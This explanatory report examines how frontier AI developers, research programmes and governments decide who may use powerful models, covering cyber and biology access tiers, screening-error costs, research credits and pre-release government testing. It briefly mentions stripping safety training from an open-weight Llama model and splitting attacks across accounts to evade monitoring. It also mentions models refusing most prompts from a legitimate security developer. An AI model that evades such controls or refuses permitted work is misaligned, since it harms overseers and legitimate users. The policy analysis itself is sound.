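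An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. For Defense Access, the organisation must confirm that staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December, the rules require phishing-resistant logins and ban long-lived keys.

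Red Team Access requires background checks, company-controlled devices, and evidence that the applicant does red-team work. An established testing firm can provide a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. An in-house team needs proof of its company's security programme, confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and evidence of skill, such as professional certificates.

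Every tier forbids some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic told an approved applicant, in an email published by Fintable (2026), that ransomware development would also remain blocked whatever the user's status. Approved users who think Claude has blocked a permitted request can ask Anthropic to review it.

Applicants can get access to Mythos 5.2 through this programme or a separate one for life scientists. Mythos is the model behind Fable 5.2 with blocks removed, so approval doesn't give users a more intelligent model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos scored 75.3% on a general test of scientific research and Fable scored 74.6%. A researcher whose work never triggers the safeguards would gain almost nothing by applying.

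Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while Anthropic considers them for a higher one. Applicants it refuses can keep using the public models and reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An organisation can also accidentally lose access by exceeding the user limit in Anthropic's developer console, which stops all its approved workspaces from working until it removes the extra users.

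### Access for biology and medicine

Biology schemes rely more on institutions. OpenAI first offered a less restricted service to selected institutions that already had service agreements with it, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. OpenAI now has one scheme for using its general models in biology and another for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for life-science research.

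To use the general models, an organisation must show that its proposed research fits its mission. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists permitted uses including vaccine and drug development, clinical work and supervised education. The terms cover ways to report misconduct, controls against misuse by employees, and a named person responsible for insider threats. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorised access or misuse. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. Customers, except some government bodies, must cover third-party claims arising from any use of their access that breaches the terms.

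GPT-Rosalind has two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Research is for frontier biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that only Research includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind, while Discovery uses a more strictly monitored version of the older 5.5 model. After an organisation passes OpenAI's review, it must accept the terms and prices before a verified administrator can activate the model.

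Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind*. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes OpenAI's sponsored access for trusted developers building defences against biological threats, so they don't have to outbid drug companies.

Anthropic took longer to open its strongest models to biologists. In August, Fable models still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, so those researchers had to use the weaker Opus models. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said the company was working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models and had enrolled its first participants. By November, life-science researchers could apply for Mythos 5.2. Approval for cybersecurity doesn't lift the biology safeguards, so a hospital that wants to test its network and design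 a drug has to apply twice.

### Choosing which defenders come first

The 2025 proposal that anticipated Glasswing set out a more general way to choose users. It called the aim *differential access*, which means shaping access so that defenders gain more from an AI model's abilities than attackers do. The approach depends on how dangerous those abilities are:

- **Promote Access:** For lower-risk abilities, the developer makes the model widely available and may encourage defenders to use it with discounts or early access.
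- **Manage Access:** For medium-risk abilities, the developer checks who users are, gives trusted defenders more and monitors what they do.
- **Deny by Default:** For the highest-risk abilities, such as those that would let a small criminal group attack like a well-funded state, only a few defenders get access. The developer or a government might keep the model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences.

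The developer first rates the model in several areas of cybersecurity, on a scale from 0 for no skill to 6 for the skill of a well-resourced state. The model's overall rating is its highest rating in any area. The developer then chooses a goal specific enough to identify the right users. "Fewer flaws in open-source software" is too vague, but a plan to catch flaws while programmers are writing code identifies the programmers and the makers of their tools as the users.

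Defenders are then ranked by *maturity* and *criticality*. A mature organisation has good security and enough skilled staff to use the model. A critical one runs something on which many people depend, such as a power grid or a popular operating system. Every user has to meet minimum standards, including no history of malicious behaviour and a good record of handling security incidents. Among those that do, the order is:

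| Priority | Type of defender | Maturity | Criticality | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Keystone defenders | High | High | Maker of a major operating system |
| First | Low-maturity critical actors | Low | High | Water company |
| Second | Force multipliers | High | Lower | Independent security researchers |

The minimum standards and the priorities can conflict. A water company with poor security may badly need help but be too vulnerable to hacking to trust with a powerful model. The proposal would give such companies extra support. A security vendor could also run the model for them, as Anthropic arranged in August with Mythos 5.

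Anthropic and OpenAI sort applicants mainly by the kind of work they do. Anthropic says running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify for Specialized Access, and Defense Access suits most such operators. Sorting by work makes sense where Anthropic can admit everyone who passes, since a water company doesn't need to be admitted before a bank if both can join within days. Ranking applicants by criticality would be more useful for Red Team Access, where high demand has slowed reviews and some applicants have to wait while Anthropic considers others.

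### Tiers run by regulators

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators rather than AI companies should set the tiers. Their model covers all kinds of AI, and each tier has a purpose:

| Tier | Purpose | Access | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Education and training | Open to all, even anonymously | Yes |
| Exploration | Research and development | Registration and identity checks that tighten as ability rises | Sometimes |
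| Frontier | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations and purposes, with full records | No |

A system's tier depends on its capability, autonomy, declared use and safety record, and on how serious the consequences could be in its field. The highest tier on any of these measures applies, so a company can't move a powerful model into the Learning tier by calling it a tutor. Autonomy has five levels, from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources or create other agents. The top two levels push even a moderately capable system towards the Frontier tier.

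National AI safety institutes would apply the rules within their countries, and an international standards body would publish common criteria. An independent body would have less reason than Anthropic to favour Anthropic's customers or turn away its rivals. It could also hear complaints from applicants a company had refused.

But Toh and Jain's tiers would restrict far more people than the companies do now. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, a frontier model, with its dangerous abilities blocked. If regulators judged it by its full capability, a novelist or an accountant would have to belong to a vetted organisation to use it. The companies' approach protects these ordinary uses as long as the blocks work. Toh and Jain's strongest argument is about open-weight models, where nobody can rely on blocks. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model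 for less than $200 of computing. The tiers could prevent future releases of this kind in countries that adopted them, but couldn't recall existing copies.

### What screening errors cost

Any check will admit some people it should refuse and refuse some it should admit. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1% of them are malicious. The checks stop 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 10% of the others:

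- Malicious applicants stopped: 100 × 90% = 90
- Malicious applicants admitted: 100 − 90 = 10
- Legitimate applicants refused: 9,900 × 10% = 990
- Legitimate applicants refused for each malicious one stopped: 990 / 90 = 11

If one in 100 applicants is malicious and the checks correctly classify 90% of both malicious and legitimate applicants, most of the people refused will be legitimate, because legitimate applicants outnumber malicious ones 99 to 1. Screening still reduces the malicious share to about one in 900 of those admitted.

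Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. If each legitimate user's access is worth $1,000 to society, the checks do more good than harm only if the average malicious user would do more than $11,000 of damage. Help with confirming a known flaw might lead to less damage than that, while help with writing new exploits could lead to far more. This is the best argument for tiers, since a single check for everybody would be too strict for the first kind of work or too lax for the second.

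Tighter checks can refuse many more legitimate users for each additional attacker they stop. If the company stopped 99% of malicious applicants but refused 30% of legitimate ones, it would admit one malicious user and refuse 2,970 legitimate users. Stopping the nine additional attackers would mean 1,980 additional refusals, or 220 per attacker. If each refusal cost a legitimate user $1,000, the tighter check would be worthwhile only if each of those attackers would have done more than $220,000 of damage.

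The share of malicious applicants matters just as much, and even the company may not know it, because it learns only about the malicious applicants it catches. If the share were 0.1% instead of 1%, the original checks would refuse 111 legitimate applicants for each malicious one they stopped.

Letting people reapply reduces wrong refusals but gives attackers another chance. Suppose every refused applicant applies once more, and the second check has the same error rates as the first, with independent errors. Then 891 of the 990 legitimate applicants and nine of the 90 malicious ones get in. The number of malicious users almost doubles, from 10 to 19. An attacker who could apply every seven days would have a better than even chance of getting in by the seventh attempt, six weeks after the first.

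In practice, the errors probably aren't independent from one application to the next. A researcher refused for having no employer will usually still have none a week later, but a criminal can use the week to prepare better false documents. Reapplication would then help malicious applicants more than these figures suggest, and legitimate ones less.

### What identity and employer reveal

Identity checks make it harder for one person to open many accounts or for a banned user to return under another name. They also deter some misuse, because the company can connect a harmful request to a person the police can find. But they don't show what a user plans to do, and many criminals could pass them with genuine passports.

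An AI company can judge a request better if it knows the applicant's employer. A security testing firm's clients pay it to break into their systems, which explains why its staff ask for exploits, and the firm could lose its business if they misused them. But the AI company approves the organisation, while individual employees type the requests. Background checks address the risk that an employee is dishonest, and strict login rules address the risk that somebody has stolen an employee's account.

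Professional certificates and published discoveries mainly show skill. Checking for them helps exclude curious beginners and people who falsely claim to work in security, but a dangerous attacker may be highly skilled too. A patient, well-funded group could also register a company, hire certified testers and wait a year. Vetting therefore works better against opportunists than against foreign intelligence services.

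Public work seems to matter a lot in applications. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reported that Anthropic had blocked its writer's work in the morning and approved the writer's application within three hours. The writer inferred from early approvals that Anthropic was looking for published research, named discoveries or conference talks connected with an organisation. This is one person's reading of a few cases, but it fits the evidence Anthropic now asks for in Red Team Access applications. A public record is hard to fake quickly, but new researchers don't have one yet, and experienced testers may have spent years on confidential work they can't show.

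### Independent researchers and small firms

Individuals can get access more easily under these schemes than under the invitation-only Glasswing. An independent researcher can now get Defense Access within days, and OpenAI accepts individual applications for Blue. But neither company normally lets individuals apply for the tier that allows the most advanced offensive work, even though independent researchers do some of that work for legitimate bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for finding flaws.

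Small firms can apply, but they need more paperwork. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a single accreditation. A smaller firm without one has to provide all of the following:

- A business registration at least one year old
- Public information about its testing services
- At least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- A contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

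Two talented founders who start a firm in March therefore have to wait until the following March, unless they earn an accepted credential sooner. Each requirement is a reasonable way to detect fake companies, but together they make wrong refusals more common among new firms than among large ones. The error rate could average 10% but be 2% for banks and 40% for start-ups.

Some developers have had trouble finding somewhere to apply. In the forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a developer who used Claude through Cursor, a programming tool, complained that most prompts ended in a refusal. Anthropic told the developer to ask Cursor about verification, but Cursor had no way to apply yet and planned to offer one to enterprise teams first. Anthropic has since listed third-party platforms among the routes to Defense and Red Team Access, though users still need a link from their platform.

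Cost adds to the disadvantage. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, an analysis from June, argued that needing both approval and a "hefty wallet" widened the gap between rich and poor defenders. A large organisation can also cover many users with one application, while an independent researcher has to complete a whole application for one person. An open-source software foundation could reduce this burden by vouching for volunteers whose work it already knows, if the AI companies accepted its word.

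### Monitoring after admission

Companies can admit more people if they can spot misuse quickly afterwards. A series of requests reveals more about a user's intent than an application form does. If someone says they test their employer's network but keeps asking about a stranger's, those requests are much better evidence of intent than a passport.

Suppose lighter checks stop only 70% of the 100 malicious applicants but refuse just 2% of the 9,900 legitimate ones. Monitoring then catches 80% of the malicious users before they do serious damage and wrongly suspends 1% of the legitimate users:

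| Method | Malicious users who escape detection | Legitimate users refused or suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Original checks | 10 | 990 |
| Lighter checks with monitoring | 6 | 295 |
| Original checks with monitoring | 2 | 1,079 |

On these invented figures, lighter checks with monitoring beat the original checks on both counts. Adding monitoring to the original checks would stop four more attackers but lose 196 legitimate users for each one. OpenAI already makes a similar trade with GPT-Rosalind, giving lower-tier users a weaker model and monitoring them more strictly.

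Monitoring requires the company to see what users do, which some customers can't allow. A bank's prompts may describe security flaws it hasn't fixed yet, and a stored collection of those prompts would be valuable to a thief. When the Cyber Verification Program began, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* excluded organisations whose contracts prevented Anthropic from keeping their data. Organisations with an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can now use the program internally without Anthropic storing their data. Anthropic is also developing a system to run automated checks on data held in the customer's own infrastructure.

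Access also depends on where a customer buys the model. Most users of Amazon's Bedrock service can't join Anthropic's programme because Anthropic requires human review of automated warnings by default, and Bedrock doesn't yet support it. OpenAI said in April that it might limit permissive models on outside platforms, where it has less information about the user and the purpose of a request.

Monitoring is useful against attacks that take many steps, because the company can close the account before the attacker finishes. An attacker can make detection harder by dividing the work among several accounts or using an open-weight model for the riskiest step. Monitoring is least useful when a single answer could enable the harm. If a model explained how to make a virus spread more easily, the user would still have the explanation after the company closed the account, so access schemes for biology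 have to do more of their checking before they admit users.

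## Research access and the judging of proposals

Programmes that give researchers free use of a model have to choose among applicants who are mostly harmless. Background checks can show who is unlikely to misuse the model, but not whose project most deserves access, so the programmes select by scholarly standing, the merit of the proposed use, or a mixture of the two.

"Research access" can mean free use of a model anyone can buy, permission to examine or alter a model's inner workings, or use of a model that its maker hasn't released. Free use mainly takes up the maker's compute. The other two can expose trade secrets or dangerous abilities, so makers grant them to far fewer people.

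### Free use of public models

OpenAI's largest scheme began on 29 July 2026 with an offer of free access for 100,000 academics through 2027. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that each successful applicant could use the company's most advanced models and invite four colleagues. Within two weeks, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications covering up to 65,000 people. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), OpenAI said it had put later applicants on a waiting list and would fill the first 10,000 seats by lottery among eligible applicants. If every applicant qualified and wanted all five seats, about 2,000 teams, or 15% of applicants, would win.

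In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the goal to 200,000 researchers and offered 50,000 new grants under a new rule, first come, first served, starting on the 23rd. Each grant now gives three people ChatGPT Plus for up to 12 months. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* says applicants must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers who have published in the past three years in one of seven fields, which include biology, engineering and mathematics but not history.

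OpenAI doesn't rank projects under either rule. It checks applicants' standing, then selects by lottery or first come, first served. The lottery would let OpenAI compare what winners and losers later achieved, provided that it accounted for losers who bought a subscription or gained access later. The terms already let OpenAI study how participants use ChatGPT and combine this with public data. The evidence it has published so far is weaker because it covers use and opinion, which can both be high without any increase in discoveries. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a report on more than 1,800 scientists, found that 68% had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas and that 98% of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

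OpenAI and Anthropic also give credits to people who study AI itself. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* offers up to $1,000 for work on subjects such as misuse, fairness and economic effects, and encourages researchers with little money to apply. Anthropic gives $1,000, or more in rare cases, for safety research it considers a high priority. The company receives thousands of applications a month and gives no reasons for refusals, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*. Neither company states an acceptance rate in these documents.

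At November prices, $1,000 buys 25 million output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2, ignoring the cost of input. That is plenty for a study that asks thousands of short questions, but it covers far fewer hard problems. At the average costs Franzen reported for FrontierCode, $1,000 would pay for about 148 tasks at the High setting but only 22 at Max.

Anthropic has a separate programme that gives free credits to scientific projects, with a focus on biology. It requires applicants to pass a biosecurity review and excludes those from several countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*.

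### The National AI Research Resource

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), gives out computing time, data and models instead of money. It began as a pilot in 2024. Its website reported more than 670 research projects, according to a copy Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* reported a $35 million award to continue it. Researchers and teachers at US universities, non-profits, public agencies and some companies can apply, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*.

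A full request to NAIRR consists of a form and a three-page document. If it arrives by the 15th, NAIRR decides by the end of the following month. Smaller start-up projects last up to three months and get an answer in about two weeks, according to UCR Research Computing's *KB008* (2026). The same guide lists credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models among the resources. An American researcher can therefore use a company's model for free without asking the company to approve the project.

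| Programme | Who it is for | Award | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Recently published faculty and postdocs in seven fields | Three Plus seats for up to 12 months | Eligibility check, then first come, first served |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers on AI safety and social effects | Up to $1,000 in credits | OpenAI reviews applications every three months |
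| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Researchers on AI safety and alignment | Usually $1,000 in credits | Anthropic reviews applications monthly |
| NAIRR start-up project | US researchers and educators | Resources for up to three months | Review in about two weeks |
| NAIRR full project | US researchers and educators | Resources for 12 months | Monthly review of a short proposal |

In its first call, the NAIRR Pilot judged proposals by their fit with the theme, readiness, feasibility and need for the resources, and by the team's experience and its estimate of how much it would use. *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* contains no criterion for how valuable the results would be, which is sensible if nobody can know that in advance. Reviewers can already check whether a team has working code and has asked for a realistic amount of computing.

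### What safety researchers need beyond a prompt box

Credits let a researcher send a model text and read the answers. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked how much research that allows. They examined which kinds of access published studies had used, interviewed AI researchers and sorted access into five categories:

| Access | What the researcher can do | Example of a use |
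|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts automatically and see answers, sometimes with the probability of each token | Measure how often the model gives false answers |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | Test whether a little training brings out a dangerous ability |
| Inspecting | Look at the weights and at the model's internal activity | Compare that activity during true and false answers |
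| Modifying | Change the weights or the activity | Check whether a suspected cause really changes the answer |
| Background information | See training data, earlier versions or related models | Find out whether the model had already seen the test questions |

Sampling a model's outputs was enough for many tests of what it can do, but not for interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers, which often requires inspecting and modifying the model itself. Some researchers had abandoned projects on behaviour that appears only in the most capable models because they couldn't get suitable access to one.

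Bucknall and Trager recommended that makers build a special research service offering fine-tuning, token probabilities, access to related models and more information about each model. They also wanted old versions to stay available. A scientist who tests Claude Fable 5 in June needs the same model to repeat the experiment in November.

Outside testers who look for dangerous abilities have a similar problem. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) noted that two organisations had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In that time, testers can easily miss an ability that careful prompting or further training would reveal. The European Union's code of practice for AI makers requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues proposed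 three levels. The lowest lets testers prompt the model and read its answers, the middle one adds a partial view of the internals, and the highest gives full access and the freedom to retrain the model.

Makers are reluctant to grant this access partly because it carries risks. Someone who can fine-tune a model may be able to remove its safeguards, and token probabilities can reveal details of its design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with temporary accounts, monitored connections and secure reading rooms, as other industries do. But these arrangements take staff time for each new group a company admits. Third-party access still depends on the developer's discretion (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

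### An unreleased Gemini and one mathematician

On 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind posted two number theory papers written with an internal version of Gemini 4 that customers could not buy. Every whole number breaks down into primes in exactly one way, but this fails in some larger number systems, and the class group measures how badly. The main paper proves that one part of this group, the 5-torsion, has an average size of exactly 2 across a family of such systems, the imaginary quadratic fields, as Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted in 1984. The main theorems of both papers passed a check in Lean 4, a language for computer-readable proofs.

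The only human collaborator was Carlo Pagano, an assistant professor at Concordia University in Canada and a visiting researcher at DeepMind. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents called Cogentic first improved a bound that had stood since 2000, then proved that the average was finite, and finally found its exact value. Pagano understood the proof well enough to see the idea behind it only after the agents had done this. He restated the idea as a general method and gave it to the agents, which used it to find a new proof of a famous theorem from 1971 and to obtain the results in the second paper.

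This is good evidence for choosing users by expertise. A proof checker could confirm the theorem, but it took a number theorist to see what else the method could do. Many people with less knowledge would have stopped at the first result, even with the same model.

It is much weaker evidence that DeepMind chose the best person. Pagano already worked there, as Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) noted, and wasn't selected through a competition. In February he had co-authored *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which tested an earlier DeepMind mathematics agent. Someone equally good at a university with no link to Google had no way to apply. Anthropic also began informally, giving selected safety researchers access to Claude from 2022, before the model was on sale, according to its *Prioritising research on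 risks posed by AI*.

When a model is new, choosing people the maker already knows is useful because the maker can trust them with confidential details, talk to them daily and fix problems quickly. However, this method is also the most likely to overlook better ideas from people the maker doesn't know.

Sometimes the scarce thing is a tool built around a model. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a DeepMind workspace in which several agents search the literature, run calculations and draft proofs while a mathematician directs them. DeepMind has given it only a limited release, although it runs on Gemini models that anyone can pay to use. A well-funded university could therefore try to build a substitute, which it couldn't do for the unreleased Gemini model.

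### How astronomers share the Hubble telescope

Long before AI companies had to, research institutions were sharing equipment without knowing how valuable the results would be. Astronomers request several times the observing time available on the Hubble Space Telescope, and nobody can buy it. The Space Telescope Science Institute in Baltimore invites proposals from anywhere in the world. Panels of astronomers grade the proposals in their own field, discard the weakest and discuss the rest. A committee that includes the panels' chairs compares the largest requests, and the institute's director makes the final decision.

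Reviewers of Hubble Space Telescope proposals used to see who had written each one. Reid (2014), in *Gender-Correlated Systematics in HST Proposal Selection*, examined 11 rounds and found that proposals led by men had done better than those led by women in every round. The gap in any single round could have been chance, but a gap in the same direction in all 11 looked systematic.

In 2018 the institute removed applicants' names from proposals and required teams to write without identifying themselves. An observer in each panel stopped any discussion of who the applicants might be. After ranking the proposals, the panel opened a separate statement of each leading team's expertise. It could reject a team that seemed unable to do the work, but it couldn't move a famous one up the list. In the first round under these rules, women's proposals succeeded 8.7% of the time and men's 8.0%, according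 to Strolger and Natarajan (2019) in *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation*. That round had only about 40 awards, so one or two different decisions would have reversed the gap. The institute also reported more awards to people who had never led a Hubble project.

An AI company has to know who is applying for access to a dangerous model, but reviewers could first rank the projects without seeing names. Security staff would then check the people behind the best ones, so an unknown applicant with a strong project would at least reach the security check.

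Hubble also shows why a committee shouldn't allocate all access. In 1995 Robert Williams, director of the Space Telescope Science Institute, used his discretionary time to point the telescope at an almost empty patch of sky for ten days. Some prominent astronomers expected the image to show little. The image, the Hubble Deep Field, contained about 3,000 galaxies, and the institute released the data to everyone at once. Directors can also waste discretionary time, but people are more likely to remember the successes.

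### Supercomputers and wartime penicillin

American supercomputer centres match the amount of review to the size of the request. Under ACCESS, the NSF programme that shares out time on many university machines, a small allocation requires only a short description, while the largest require a full proposal, which a committee reviews. The reviewers mostly consider whether the researchers will use the machines efficiently. They don't judge the science again if another agency has already judged and funded it.

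A team can therefore start small, measure how its program runs and use the results to support a request for more. NAIRR's start-up projects work the same way, and Arrow recommended something similar for research in general. This approach suits frontier models well because a maker can raise an account's limit in seconds. OpenAI's credits are harder to extend. A researcher who uses up the $1,000 has to submit a new application describing progress so far, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

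Penicillin is a harsher example, because refusal could mean death. In 1943 most of the American supply went to the armed forces. A National Research Council committee, chaired by the Boston physician Chester Keefer, shared out what was left for civilians. Doctors had to apply with details of the patient and, if they received the drug, report the results. Keefer favoured serious infections that older drugs had failed to cure and that penicillin seemed likely to cure, and cases that would teach doctors how to use it. That August his committee published results from 500 patients, which helped later users of the drug.

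Treating one patient thus also helped doctors treat the next. No patient would have paid for that benefit, and selling to the highest bidder would have produced few comparable records. Research on AI models likewise helps later researchers when people publish what worked and what didn't. But Anthropic's published rules for its $1,000 credits don't require recipients to report results.

Keefer's committee also made a serious mistake. Early patients with bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart, did badly on small doses, so the committee stopped supplying penicillin for it. Leo Loewe, a doctor in Brooklyn, got some directly from Pfizer, gave much larger doses and reported in early 1944 that seven patients had recovered. The committee's rule, based on early evidence, had nearly prevented the experiment that proved it wrong. An AI company could make the same mistake by refusing a whole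 field access after a few poor results with last year's model. One protection is to keep a small supply outside the main committee's control, as Hubble's director did.

The rationing ended as production grew. From May 1944, hospitals distributed the civilian supply with far less central review, and ordinary sales began in March 1945.

### How far reviewers agree

All these systems except OpenAI's lottery and queue rely on someone's judgement of a proposal. The TASTE study found weak agreement about AI safety experiments, and older studies of research grants suggest that the problem extends beyond AI safety.

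In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon gave 150 NSF proposals to a second set of reviewers. About half had won funding the first time. The new reviewers would have reversed roughly a quarter of the decisions, compared with half for a coin toss, so whether an applicant won funding depended heavily on who reviewed the proposal.

Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different ones. However, all 25 had eventually won funding, so the test contained no bad proposals. The study shows that experts struggle to rank good projects, but it provides little evidence about whether they can recognise a hopeless one.

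Reviewers seem to have some ability to predict which projects will be more successful. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) followed more than 130,000 projects funded by NIH. Projects with scores one standard deviation worse produced 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer highly cited papers, after allowing for the applicants' earlier records. Citations are an imperfect measure of worth, and nobody could observe what the rejected projects would have produced.

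These findings are consistent if reviewers can spot the weakest and some of the strongest proposals but can't reliably rank the large group in between. A partial lottery is designed for that situation. Reviewers remove the unsuitable applications, may fund a few outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a partial lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 63% found the lottery acceptable for these grants and 25% didn't, but only 40% wanted one for other kinds of grant. Winners liked it more than losers did. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications, so it may save reviewers' time without saving applicants much.

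### Delay and the cost of applying

A slow review does more harm when the resource soon goes out of date. Hubble's cameras stay useful for years, but Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.2 in five months. OpenAI reviews applications for its research credits every three months and then takes four to six weeks to issue them, so an applicant who just misses a review waits about four months to start. The credits work on any public model, so the researcher can use the newest one when the credits arrive. With early access to an unreleased model, the same delay would use up most of the head start.

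Long proposals also waste effort. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert et al., 2013) found that Australian health researchers spent an average of 38 working days on each new application. That may be reasonable for a grant that pays a team for years, but not for $1,000 of credits. Suppose an application takes two days of a researcher's time at $400 a day, and one in ten succeeds. Ten applicants would then spend $8,000 worth of time competing for $1,000 of credits. A half-hour form would reduce that to $250.

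Short application forms shift the burden from applicants to reviewers. If 3,000 applications arrive in a month and each gets ten minutes, reading them takes 500 hours, or about three people working full-time for that month, and the scores would still be rough. For small awards, an eligibility check followed by a lottery is probably better than trying to pick the best projects. The case for careful review is stronger when the award is large, or when the model is dangerous enough that somebody has to examine the project anyway.

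### Favour to the established

Reviewers who can't judge an idea tend to look at the record of the person who had it. This is partly reasonable, because past success is some evidence of ability. But success also brings resources that lead to more success. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared young Dutch researchers whose scores fell just above and just below the line for a grant. Over the next eight years, the first group won more than twice as much research funding as the second, although the two had been almost equally good.

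Early access to a frontier model could have the same effect. A laboratory that gets the model first publishes more, and its publications then help it qualify for the next model. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warned that access schemes for academics might entrench the inequalities they are supposed to reduce. Most active scientists can meet OpenAI's requirement of a recent publication, but an invitation based on working for the model's maker is far more selective.

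Programmes can counteract this with little effort by hiding names, reserving places for first-time applicants or, as OpenAI does with its research credits, giving priority to people with little money. Each of these measures loses some information. A team that has never run a large experiment is more likely to run it badly, so it makes sense to start with a small allocation.

### When a company chooses who studies it

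An AI company decides which researchers get credits, who can examine its model's internals and how long they have, even though it can lose a great deal if a researcher finds that the model deceives people. The Space Telescope Science Institute, by contrast, has nothing to lose if an astronomer finds that a galaxy is smaller than expected.

Anthropic's rules for outside researchers allow it to reject an application for any reason. Its Usage Policy also applies to researchers who deliberately try to make Claude misbehave, so their accounts can trigger enforcement. Those who work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask for an exemption through that employee. Others can apply to a paid programme for finding ways around the safeguards. A critic with no contacts at the company therefore has fewer options than a researcher who has them, even if Anthropic doesn't intend this.

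None of this proves that companies reject critics. With thousands of applicants for a few awards, refusals are to be expected, and Anthropic could hardly write to each applicant. But outsiders could not tell a fair process from a biased one. Researchers may also choose safer subjects to keep their access, which would not show up in a list of rejected applications.

The company has the least influence over access to public models, because a refused researcher can pay for credits or apply to NAIRR. An independent fund could buy more credits for such researchers. For deeper work, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow agreed rules, and that they let outside bodies such as universities help decide who qualifies. A company could still refuse someone who posed a security risk, as long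 as it gave its reasons to the outside body.

Even if a university panel awarded research time, the company would still decide which models researchers could see. Government testing bodies get some access before release, but a university panel can't award time on a model the company hasn't announced.

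## Government selection of early users

Governments first asked AI companies for access to new models so that officials could test them. By the summer of 2026, the US government also helped decide who could use the models next, and for a few weeks it approved the users of the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Early access for British testers

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the country "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. He did not say how early, for which models, or what would happen if testers found something dangerous. Britain set up its testing body, now called AISI, that November. A year later AISI and its American counterpart published the results of tests they had run on a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

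AISI now gets more than early access to models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists AISI among the groups that together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. AISI has also tested OpenAI's Astra models with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

This access still depends on companies' agreement, since no British law requires them to hand over a model. AISI's access also has little effect on other users, because testing uses a small amount of compute for a few weeks and AISI has no formal say in which hospitals or security firms get the model afterwards.

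### The order of 2 June 2026

In the spring of 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend its Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough compute. By early May some officials wanted the government to see new models first, without a power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). American officials had tested models on similar terms since 2024, but Mythos Preview gave them a reason to ask for more.

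President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary procedure:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The decision rests on a classified test of the model's ability in cybersecurity.
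2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
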